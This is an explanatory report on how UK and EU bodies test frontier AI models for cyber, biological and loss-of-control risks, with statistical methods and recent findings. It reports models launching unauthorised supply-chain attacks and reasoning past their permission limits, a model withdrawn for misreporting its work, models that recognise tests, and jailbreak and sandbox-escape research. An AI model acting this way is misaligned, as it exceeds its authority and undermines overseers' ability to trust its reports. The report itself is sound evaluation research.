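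Some long tasks have a single pass mark, and for others testers give points for each stage. Testers also grade the tasks by difficulty. AISI's cyber tasks range from apprentice level to work requiring up to ten years' experience, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

Tests can also measure a model's ability by how long the tasks it completes would take a skilled person. Suppose a model completes 90% of the tasks that take a professional 15 minutes, 60% of those that take an hour and 30% of those that take four hours. Its "50% time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is between one and four hours. Task length here means the professional's time; the model may finish in minutes. Test tasks have clear instructions and a definite end, which real projects often lack, so the horizon overstates how much ordinary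 work a model could take over.

### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a long task set in a whole simulated network. AISI worked with the American security company SpecterOps on the Zero Energy range, and the NCSC helped review its defences, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network has separate zones for the fictional company's ordinary business, its system management and its research. The model starts at a computer connected to the network but with no login. AISI tells it only the goal, which is to recover the scrambled form of the research administrator's password.

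AISI records whether the model recovers the password. It also records the time taken, the amount of text the model processes and the cost, which give some idea of how many criminals could afford such an attack.

AISI's earlier ranges contained a planted route for the attacker, but Zero Energy has none, according to the Engadget article *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A planted route lets testers count the stages a model completes. Without one, the model has to find weaknesses that the designers didn't put there, so success is stronger evidence of skill.

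A range leaves out much of what protects a real company. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no security staff watching for intruders. It also had no cloud services or real users, which most companies have. A model that succeeds has beaten the technical defences, but security staff might have caught it. A set-up error also placed the models further inside the network than AISI intended, so the next version will test one start outside the network and another inside, Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

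### Controlled trials and persuasion experiments

Measuring how much a model could help a human attacker requires a controlled trial, also known as an uplift study. AISI did not use Zero Energy for this purpose. In an uplift study, researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups and set both the same task. One group has ordinary internet access, and the other has the model as well. In biology, researchers choose a harmless task that needs some of the same skills as a dangerous one. The difference between the groups' results is an estimate of how much the model helped.

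Trials that compare people working with and without a model need many volunteers. Suppose 12 of 40 people succeed with the model and 6 of 40 succeed without it. The success rate doubles from 15% to 30%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +33 percentage points. The result is consistent with the model giving no help or a great deal of help. Recruiting more people takes time, and the developer may release a better model before the researchers finish.

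Persuasion experiments use a similar design to study manipulation. Participants say how far they agree with a claim, discuss it with a model and then answer again, while a control group talks about something unrelated. The score is the average change in opinion compared with that of the control group. AISI published large persuasion experiments with conversational AI in *Science* in December 2025.

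Researchers can vary the model or its instructions to learn what makes it persuasive. But participants have agreed to read the model's messages, which voters can ignore. Opinions that shift during a ten-minute chat may also shift back within weeks, so an experiment without a follow-up survey is weak evidence of how a model would affect an election.

### Red-teaming of safeguards

Red-teamers look for a jailbreak, a way to make the model answer requests it should refuse. The most serious kind, a "universal" jailbreak, works on many different requests. Testers can record how long they need to find one, how many requests on a fixed list it gets the model to answer, and whether the answers are accurate enough to be useful. Red-teaming applies mainly to weapons and cyber risks, where a developer wants to keep an ability the model already has away from some users.

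Developers usually layer refusals, classifiers and monitoring, so an outsider who sees a request fail can't tell which one stopped it. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* reports that OpenAI therefore let AISI read its safety monitor's reasoning. Live signals from the classifiers also helped testers find more sophisticated weaknesses and helped the companies fix them faster.

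A successful jailbreak proves that a model's safeguards have a gap, but failing to find one is weaker evidence that the safeguards hold, because it shows only what one team could do in the time it had. Automation lets testers search further, and in February 2026 AISI introduced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks.

### Tests of tendency

Researchers test a model's tendency to misbehave by creating a situation in which it could do so without being asked. In one set of simulations, AISI measured the share of runs in which an agent carried out a supply-chain attack without permission. Such an attack involves tampering with software that other organisations will install.

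Researchers can then change one detail, such as how clearly the instructions state the limits, to find out what causes the behaviour. AISI has studied such influences and tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Its RealityTest measures, in five languages and in both text and speech, whether a system admits to being an AI when a user asks.

A clean test record can be misleading. If a model follows its instructions in all of 200 test runs, its true rate of misbehaviour in similar situations could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a model that carries out a million such tasks a day would misbehave about 15,000 times a day. Situations that nobody thought to simulate could lead to more incidents, and a model may behave better than usual when it recognises a test.

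The risk of loss of control also depends on a model's abilities, since a model that tries to escape is much less dangerous if it lacks the skills to do so. AISI's RepliBench therefore measures the skills a model would need to copy itself, and SandboxEscapeBench tests whether an agent can break out of the sealed environment where testers run it.

### One evaluation in Inspect, from start to finish

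AISI released Inspect, its free testing software, in April 2024. Suppose a tester wants to know how well a new model solves small hacking puzzles. The evaluation could run as follows:

1. The tester prepares a dataset of 50 puzzles. Each entry contains the instruction, any files the model needs and the correct answer, which is a string of characters hidden on a practice computer.
2. She selects the model and gives it tools, such as a command line and a way to run Python programs. She also limits how much text it can process on each puzzle.
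3. Inspect opens a sandbox, here a practice computer that she has cut off from the internet. The model reads the instruction and replies with a command. Inspect runs the command in the sandbox and returns the output, and the exchange continues until the model submits an answer or reaches the limit.
4. The scorer, a short program, compares the answer with the correct string and records 1 for a match or 0 for a failure.
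5. Inspect repeats each puzzle ten times, each time in a fresh sandbox, because a model can solve a puzzle once and fail it the next time.
6. The summary shows 310 successes in 500 runs, or 62%. Inspect also saves a transcript of every run.

How precise is the 62% as a guide to similar puzzles? If all 500 runs were independent, the standard error, a measure of chance variation, would be

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 500) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points.

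But a model tends to solve the same puzzles each time. In the extreme case, it solves 31 puzzles in every run and the other 19 in none. The repeats then add no information, and the calculation should use 50 instead of 500:

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 50) ≈ 0.069, or 6.9 points.

The right figure normally lies between the two. AISI has published HiBayES, a statistical framework that accounts for such grouping. AISI's optstop tool saves computing power by adding runs where the result is uncertain and stopping where it is precise enough.

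Written answers are harder to mark than a hidden string. Testers often have another model grade them against a list of criteria, and then they need to check the grader. Emmerson and colleagues, who built their system on Inspect, compared two model graders with human ones using kappa, which discounts agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders agree on 90% of the answers and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. The study reports values of 0.78 to 0.82, similar to the agreement between two people. One of the model graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused to score 12 of the sampled responses, so safeguards can interfere with the grading as well as the test.

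The tester should read some of the transcripts before she relies on the 62%. A run may have failed because a tool crashed, or succeeded through a shortcut that the puzzle's designer overlooked. AISI offers two further tools for this, Inspect Scout and Transect.

### How testers bring out a model's full ability

The model scored 62% with one set of instructions, tools and limits. To find out what it can do at its best, the tester sets some puzzles aside and practises on the others. She reads the transcripts for avoidable failures, such as stopping early or losing track of what it has already tried. She might then improve the instructions or give the model a file for notes. Finally, she tests the improved version on the puzzles she set aside, so that changes that help only on the practice puzzles don't inflate the score. AISI published its protocol for such elicitation experiments in July 2025.

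Test results also depend on how much computing a test allows. AISI and the security company Irregular found that testers need to allow a large amount to see what recent models can do in cyber tasks. AISI later showed that raising the limit also changes how fast the most advanced models appear to be improving.

Running more attempts can matter as much as running longer ones. A model that fails a task 12 times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as about 22%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

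An ability score is a minimum estimate of what a model can do, because a tester can always try one more improvement. Engadget reports that AISI described the Zero Energy results as a minimum. The model might have performed better with improved software around it, a larger budget or a human guide.

Some tests use models without safeguards. Whittaker reports that OpenAI gave AISI "helpful-only" versions of its models, which don't refuse requests, for AISI's work on biological misuse. A helpful-only model's score indicates what a criminal could do after breaking the safeguards or stealing the model, and red-teaming indicates how hard the safeguards are to break. The developer needs both results because weak safeguards need urgent repair if the model is dangerous but matter little if it can't do any damage.

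### From a test score to a judgment about risk

An evaluator needs a scenario, a threshold and an estimate of harm to turn a score into a judgment about risk. For example, the scenario might be that criminals use a model to break into companies' networks and demand a ransom. They have to get in, take control, avoid the security staff and collect the money. Zero Energy mainly tests whether the model can take control.

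The evaluator should set the threshold before the test, because this makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. For example, a developer might decide that a model needs stronger safeguards if it takes control in at least half of its runs, at a cost of less than €500 per run.

The estimate of harm compares the world with and without the model:

extra harm = (attempts × success rate × loss per success, with the model) − (the same product without it)

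Suppose, using invented figures, that criminals now make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success costs the victim €2 million. The annual loss is €40 million. If the model raises the success rate to 5%, the loss rises to €100 million, an increase of €60 million. If the rate rises only to 2.5%, the increase is €10 million. If the rate reaches 5% and the model also lets beginners join in, so that there are ten times as many attempts, the increase is €960 million. The same test score would be compatible with all three increases.

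The weakest step is therefore inferring the change in real attacks from a test score. Governments and insurers can count cybercrime attacks and correct their estimates, but they have very few biological weapons cases to learn from. The International AI Safety Report finds substantial uncertainty about how much AI's abilities in biology and chemistry increase real-world risk, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*. Estimates for loss of control have an even weaker basis, because researchers can't use past cases to work out how often it would happen on a large scale.

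The British government tried early on to connect its tests to real harm. DSIT's *Accessible Cyber Attacks Evaluations and Research* (2024) records a £459,000 contract with the company Pattern Labs. The work included planning tests for AI abilities that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse "compared to non-AI baselines". The comparison is necessary because a model that only repeats what a search engine would find adds little danger.

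Evaluators can also use test results in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In November 2024, AISI published a template for arguing that a system is safe because it lacks offensive cyber abilities. Once a model passes a demanding test such as Zero Energy, its developer can no longer rely on this argument and has to show that the safeguards are strong enough. AISI published an example of a safety case based on safeguards in 2025.

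Some researchers combine ability and behaviour in one rating. Emmerson and colleagues use the formula

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

where s is the model's safety score, c its general capability and w the weight given to capability. A model with s = 80 and c = 50 gets 80 if w is 0, about 63 if w is 0.5 and 50 if w is 1. Users of the team's public dashboard can choose w, and their choice can change which model ranks as safer. No test result can settle which weight is right. The capability figure is also a general index, so it doesn't show whether a model is good at biology or hacking in particular. The researchers say that their dashboard is not a complete measure of systemic risk or legal compliance, but this is easy to miss. In their survey, only 10 of 21 users said they understood what the score does not represent.

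Data from real use could complement tests done before release, and the AI Office discussed how at a meeting with the Code's signatories on 17 July 2026, as CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports. A provider might find, for example, that criminals rarely use an ability that worried its testers, or that they use it in a way nobody had foreseen.

### The EU's work on methods

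In the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories acknowledge that finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge". The AI Office has hired contractors to help, through a call for tenders worth €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Four of the contract's six lots cover the Code's risks, one covers "sociotechnical" risks, which come from how people and institutions use AI, and one pays for software and cloud computing to test agents. The cyber offence lot has a budget of €2 million, and the weapons and loss-of-control lots have €1.8 million each, according to *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

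The European Commission's tender notice, *Belgija*, copied on a Lithuanian website, describes the contractors' work. For each risk, the contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to develop scenarios and thresholds. They also build new tests, adapt public ones and write a standard procedure for assessing the results. The office can order red-teaming or uplift studies when it needs them, and it receives regular briefings on new models and incidents.

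The Commission will keep the new tests private, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers. The thresholds are meant to guide further testing and have no legal force of their own, but they could help the AI Office challenge a developer that has set itself a lenient limit.

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, leads the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, one of the groups that urged the Commission to use its powers firmly. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) names three subcontractors: GovAI for threat scenarios, Nemesys Insights for weapons expertise and Equistamp for building the tests. FAR.AI will also carry out red-teaming for the manipulation lot. SecureBio (2026) had already won a contract for biological evaluations from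 the US government's testing centre, so American and European officials will draw on some of the same expertise.

The consultancy Technopolis Group won the sociotechnical lot with partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO and Algorithm Audit. The work started in January 2026 and will run until the end of 2028. FAR.AI announced its own three-year project in February. Both projects were in their first year when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August.

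The Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, has worked more on which models to test. From September 2024 to June 2025 it coordinated a pool of experts on how to classify general-purpose models and decide when they might pose systemic risk. Their work produced six reports and informed the Commission's guidelines, according to the European Commission (2025). The centre's staff also helped write the paper on proportionate testing by Mougan and colleagues. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) concludes from that paper that researchers who develop a test should document its effectiveness and burden and compare them with those of other tests.

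The scientific panel that advises the AI Office has 60 members, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Selected to serve on the EU AI Act Scientific Panel*. One of them, Zhijing Jin, co-authored Emmerson's study. The Commission also created the post of lead scientific adviser within the office to ensure the scientific quality of its model evaluations.

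## What have the tests found, and what changed as a result?

AISI's clearest published finding is that models have become much better at attacking computer networks. In April 2026 the strongest model it had tested finished a simulated attack on a weakly defended network in three of ten attempts. By the end of November, two newer models had broken into a better defended network in every run they completed. Developers have repaired safeguards after outside tests, and the UK government has warned businesses. But there is no publicly documented case of an AISI finding stopping or delaying a release, and the EU's AI Office has published no results from tests of its own.

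### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

The Last Ones is a cyber range of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model was the first to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access.

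Mythos Preview did not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. It got stuck on the part of the range made up of ordinary computers, so the failure is poor evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a later version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

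Six successes look twice as good as three, but chance plays a large part in ten attempts. The Wilson interval, which suits small samples, gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the interval is (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%.

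| Model | Range | Completed | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

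The intervals for the two Mythos versions overlap between 31% and 60%. If both had a true success rate of 45%, their results would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The results on The Last Ones alone therefore don't show that the newer version was better. Cooling Tower provides stronger evidence, because the earlier version never finished it.

After the Mythos tests, AISI built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. According to Engadget, AISI had expected that no model released in 2026 would solve the hardest one, Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest solution, the one reported in headlines, took five hours. Help Net Security reported that its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also covers GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model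 that failed every attempt.

The models succeeded in all 23 completed runs, so the small number of runs is less of a problem. But every run attacked the same network, Zero Energy, so the intervals cover only how reliably the models beat that network and can't be extended to others. A single mistake in its design could have helped the models in all 23 runs, and AISI did make the set-up error that gave them access to protected internal services. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well on simulated machines.

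The security company Irregular found a similar improvement but also clearer limits. It reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of its 226 cyber challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

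Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the Zero Energy result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Based on the security practices the NCSC commonly sees, he also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He noted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks.

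### How fast are hacking abilities growing?

AISI tracks progress by time horizon, which here means the length of cyber task that a model completes successfully 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the leading models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, which raises the implied growth over a year from almost threefold to almost sixfold.

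Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of faster growth, partly because its tasks had become too easy. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. AISI also limits the text a model can process per task to a fortieth of what it allows on its cyber ranges. Without this limit, the models would succeed so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

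The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Still, the February figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from software tasks tested by METR, an American research non-profit. The evidence is therefore much stronger for rapid growth than for any exact rate.

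Some of these qualifications disappeared when the finding reached the public. On 15 April Liz Kendall, a cabinet minister, wrote an open letter to business leaders about the Mythos results. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* says AISI found that frontier model capabilities were doubling every four months. A reader might wrongly conclude that models were becoming twice as good at everything, when AISI had measured only the length of certain self-contained cyber tasks.

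### How soon can anyone download the same abilities?

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading closed ones at hacking in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 cyber tasks. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which puts the lag at four months. On a cyber range called The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it, the previous November. AISI considers the range result weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than tasks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

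Open models can also be much cheaper to run. A full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. DeepSeek's model was weaker on this range, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

If the same lag applied to GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, open models would match its hacking skill between January and April 2027. Haigh predicted this would happen during 2027. But AISI measured the lag for open models that matched the frontier models of late 2025 and early 2026, and it cautioned that open models might not repeat the later jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

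AISI sometimes tests an open model before its developer publishes the weights. In July it tested Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with the US government's testing centre, CAISI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the model's release date as 16 July, with the weights due by 27 July. The testers found that Kimi K3 was behind the leading closed American models. If they had found something alarming, they would have had only a few days to persuade Moonshot not to publish the weights.

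### Biology, chemistry and influence

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, summarised two years of tests. According to DSIT, models outperformed researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not previously have done. The laboratory finding matters more for safety because such work is closer to what somebody making a weapon would have to do, though the tasks in these studies are harmless.

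The government said the report would become a regular publication, but AISI's posts up to late October 2026 include no second edition. AISI's newer work on biology has focused on safeguards. In October it reported on protein models whose developers had left dangerous material out of the training data. Leaving it out was effective, but further training could undo the effect, which is a serious weakness in a model that anyone can download.

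Evidence from outside government suggests AI models' biological abilities are improving more slowly than their hacking skills. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models, with no clear jump in ability. The risk may still be high, because the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, was already highly capable in biology.

AISI also studies forms of influence other than persuasion. In April 2026 it reported that the phrasing of a user's message affects sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. This complicates any single score for manipulation, because two people who phrase the same question differently could get more or less flattering answers. AISI's RepliBench tests of self-replication date from April 2025, so their first published results cover models that are now several generations old.

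### Attacks that nobody asked for

On 28 September AISI published results from its simulations of unauthorised supply-chain attacks. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. GPT-5.5 never completed one, but AISI gave it a smaller set of tests.

AISI ran the simulations without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and no real organisation was harmed. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra attacked unlisted targets even though the instructions stated that anything not listed was off limits. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was outside its permission but went ahead on the grounds that the action was harmless or not expressly forbidden.

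AISI acknowledged that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation, but still counted these actions as failures to follow instructions. In AISI's July tests, agents had taken unauthorised action against real targets. The increase from 6.3% to 29.2% probably reflects greater skill as well as a stronger tendency to break the rules. A weaker model might start just as many attacks but complete fewer of them, so counting only completed attacks can't show how much each cause contributed.

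### What did developers repair?

Safeguards have become harder to break. DSIT reported that AISI's red team needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak for a leading model but several hours for one from a later generation, about 40 times as long. AISI still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

In 2025, AISI red-teamed OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that can carry out tasks on a computer, and found more than a dozen weaknesses. OpenAI said it had responded with software fixes, changes to how it enforces its policies and further training for its classifiers. The only public account of how well these changes worked comes from OpenAI.

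A private evaluation in autumn 2026 shows more clearly how testing led to a fix. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, three weeks before its launch. Its testers asked the model for help evading the checks that companies use to keep dangerous genetic material from customers. With OpenAI's separate classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the same test.

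This account is stronger evidence than a developer's announcement because outside testers repeated the test after the fix. But the weakness affected only one layer of protection. Versions with all the safeguards intended for the public refused the requests throughout, so the fix added protection in case the classifiers failed.

OpenAI also made changes after its own tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on the company's safety report, quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted which dangerous requests its new models refuse after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse. The quoted passage doesn't credit AISI or any other outside tester.

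Testing can also lead to repairs in other companies' software. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes an in-house hacking test in which the model found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers.

### Have government tests stopped or delayed a release?

No public evidence shows that government tests have led a developer to cancel a release. The clearest cancellation came in September 2026, when OpenAI dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits or describe its work accurately to users. OpenAI attributed the decision to its own testing. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision on the day AISI published its supply-chain simulations, but AISI's study concerned the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

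OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra after AISI had tested it. OpenAI may have judged that its safeguards and monitoring would keep the risk of unauthorised attacks acceptable in public use. AISI's results don't show whether that judgement would be correct, because AISI tested the model without those safeguards.

The Zero Energy result also came late. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and AISI published its findings two weeks later. A company that learns of a serious problem four days before a launch can postpone the launch, but otherwise has little time to design and test a new safeguard.

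The result also surprised OpenAI less than it surprised AISI. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level on its own scale of cyber risk. A model can reach that level by, for example, planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when told only the goal. Zero Energy tests something very similar, and AISI's researchers said their findings supported the Critical rating for both Astra models, according to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). The test therefore gave the public independent support for OpenAI's earlier judgement.

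AISI talks to developers before they announce their models, so its private advice may have led companies to add safeguards or move launch dates without disclosing AISI's role. No public list compares AISI's findings with the companies' decisions, so outsiders cannot calculate how often a test changes a release. The known cases indicate that outside tests can lead to better safeguards, but there is no evidence that AISI has persuaded a company to give up a release it wanted.

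### What did the British government do with the findings?

AISI's cyber tests have most visibly led to warnings to potential victims. In her April letter, Kendall urged company boards to discuss cyber risk regularly and rehearse their response to an attack. After Zero Energy, the NCSC advised organisations to fix known flaws within hours instead of days, and to assume that old internet-facing systems they can't repair or monitor may already be compromised.

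Haigh acknowledged that the advice wasn't new, though the urgency was. The advice doesn't depend on developers' cooperation, so it is also useful against open models and human criminals. But it leaves the work and cost to the organisations under threat, many of which already struggle with basic security. The government has not published figures on how many followed the advice.

Officials are also using the models for defence. Two government pilot schemes used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in public systems, according to ITPro. The results don't show whether defenders can fix flaws as quickly as attackers find new ones.

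### What has the AI Office published?

The AI Office has published no findings from its own model evaluations, if it has carried out any. This is partly because its powers took effect only in August 2026, after AISI had published both sets of Mythos results.

Most of the EU system's evidence is also in the Model Reports that companies send to the AI Office, and the public sees a summary at most. A full report could contain trade secrets or instructions for getting past a safeguard, so there are good reasons not to publish all of it.

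The AI Office may therefore know more than AISI about some models, especially about how a company decided that a risk was acceptable. Outsiders can't judge whether the office used that knowledge well. Developers' public safety reports provide some of the missing information, but the companies choose what to include. AISI also chooses what it publishes, but it has released enough figures on its cyber tests for others to question its conclusions.

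## How far can the results be trusted?

A model's success at a dangerous task is usually better evidence of what it can do than a failure is. A model may fail because the testers gave it too little computing power, or because it detected the test and held back. A success can also mislead, if the model cheated or the simulated target was easier than a real one. Testers in the EU and the UK both face these problems, but they matter more to a regulator that has to defend its decision in court.

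### Small budgets hide ability

An agent uses tokens whenever it reasons, runs a command or checks a result. Testers cap the number it may use and record a failure if it reaches the cap before it finishes. To measure the cap's effect, AISI ran frontier models with small and large budgets on tests of hacking, programming, mathematics and other fields. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models solved about 8% of its shorter hacking tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model finished The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack, with a budget of less than 30 million.

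A larger budget gives the model room to recover from a mistake and try another route within one long attempt. Testers can also split the budget among several attempts, which raises the chance that one works.

Caps affect long tasks most. AISI's rough figures are thousands of tokens for a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A low cap therefore cuts off the hardest tasks and leaves the easy ones untouched, which makes the leading models look weaker and their progress slower:

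| | 2.5 million tokens per task | 50 million tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Longest hacking tasks that leading models complete 80% of the time | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |
| Time in which that length doubles | 67–91 days | 40–50 days |

The doubling times come from The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. They cover models released over the past year, so they aren't directly comparable with AISI's February estimate of 4.7 months, which covers a longer period.

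AISI published these results on 3 July 2026. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) noted that low-budget tests could distort decisions about whether to release a model. Suppose a developer's framework under the EU's Code of Practice calls for stronger safeguards once a model can reliably complete an eight-hour hacking task. A leading model would be far below that limit if tested with the smaller budget in the table, but far above it with the larger one. The limit therefore means little unless the framework also fixes the budget. The Code requires enough computing power for long runs but doesn't specify an amount.

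The same problem affects the step-by-step approach of Mougan and colleagues, since a model can fail every run of the first test because the test's budget was too small for any model to succeed.

Always using the largest possible token budget would waste tokens. On a set of health questions, AISI found that every model stopped improving within the usual budget, probably because a model can't check a medical answer the way it can check a program by running it. AISI now tests models at several budgets and is working on a "minimum informative budget", the point at which more tokens no longer extend what the model can do. It also wants to predict results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones.

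AISI hasn't yet found the point at which a larger token budget stops improving results on network attacks. On two of its older cyber ranges, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A criminal could easily afford more computing than some tests allow.

### Models can often recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Many clues can reveal a test, such as unusually tidy instructions or a company that doesn't exist. In an experiment it reported in April 2026, AISI placed an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its own research platform and tried to hide where the agent was. The agent still worked out AISI's name and the identity of one of the people running it.

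Researchers usually measure how well a model can tell tests from real conversations by showing it records of both and asking which is which. They report a figure called AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. In 2025, Needham and colleagues found values of up to 0.83. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which has two co-authors from AISI, tested 12 models on 746 records and found values from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest.

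The rise from 0.83 to 0.89 is weak evidence of progress because the two studies used different records. Scores also depend on how the question is worded. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions could lower a model's score by up to 0.08, more than the 0.06 difference between the studies. Their comparison of models from the same developer is more convincing because those models faced the same records. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model was better at spotting tests than the developer's older models.

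A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested, so testers also count how often models mention a test unprompted in their chain of thought. Anthropic reported in 2025 that this rate rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In June 2026 it described the rate for Claude Sonnet 5 as significantly higher than for earlier models. Anthropic acknowledges in its safety report on Mythos 5 that such counts miss some awareness because it is "not always verbalized".

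Testers who look for test awareness in a model's written responses may miss most of it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used a probe, a simple statistical tool that reads a model's internal values, on six open-weight models. In every model, the probe distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's written responses showed no awareness of a test, and the probe's reading was a poor guide to which responses showed awareness. These models are much smaller than the frontier ones, so the exact figures may not carry over.

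### Does awareness change what a model does?

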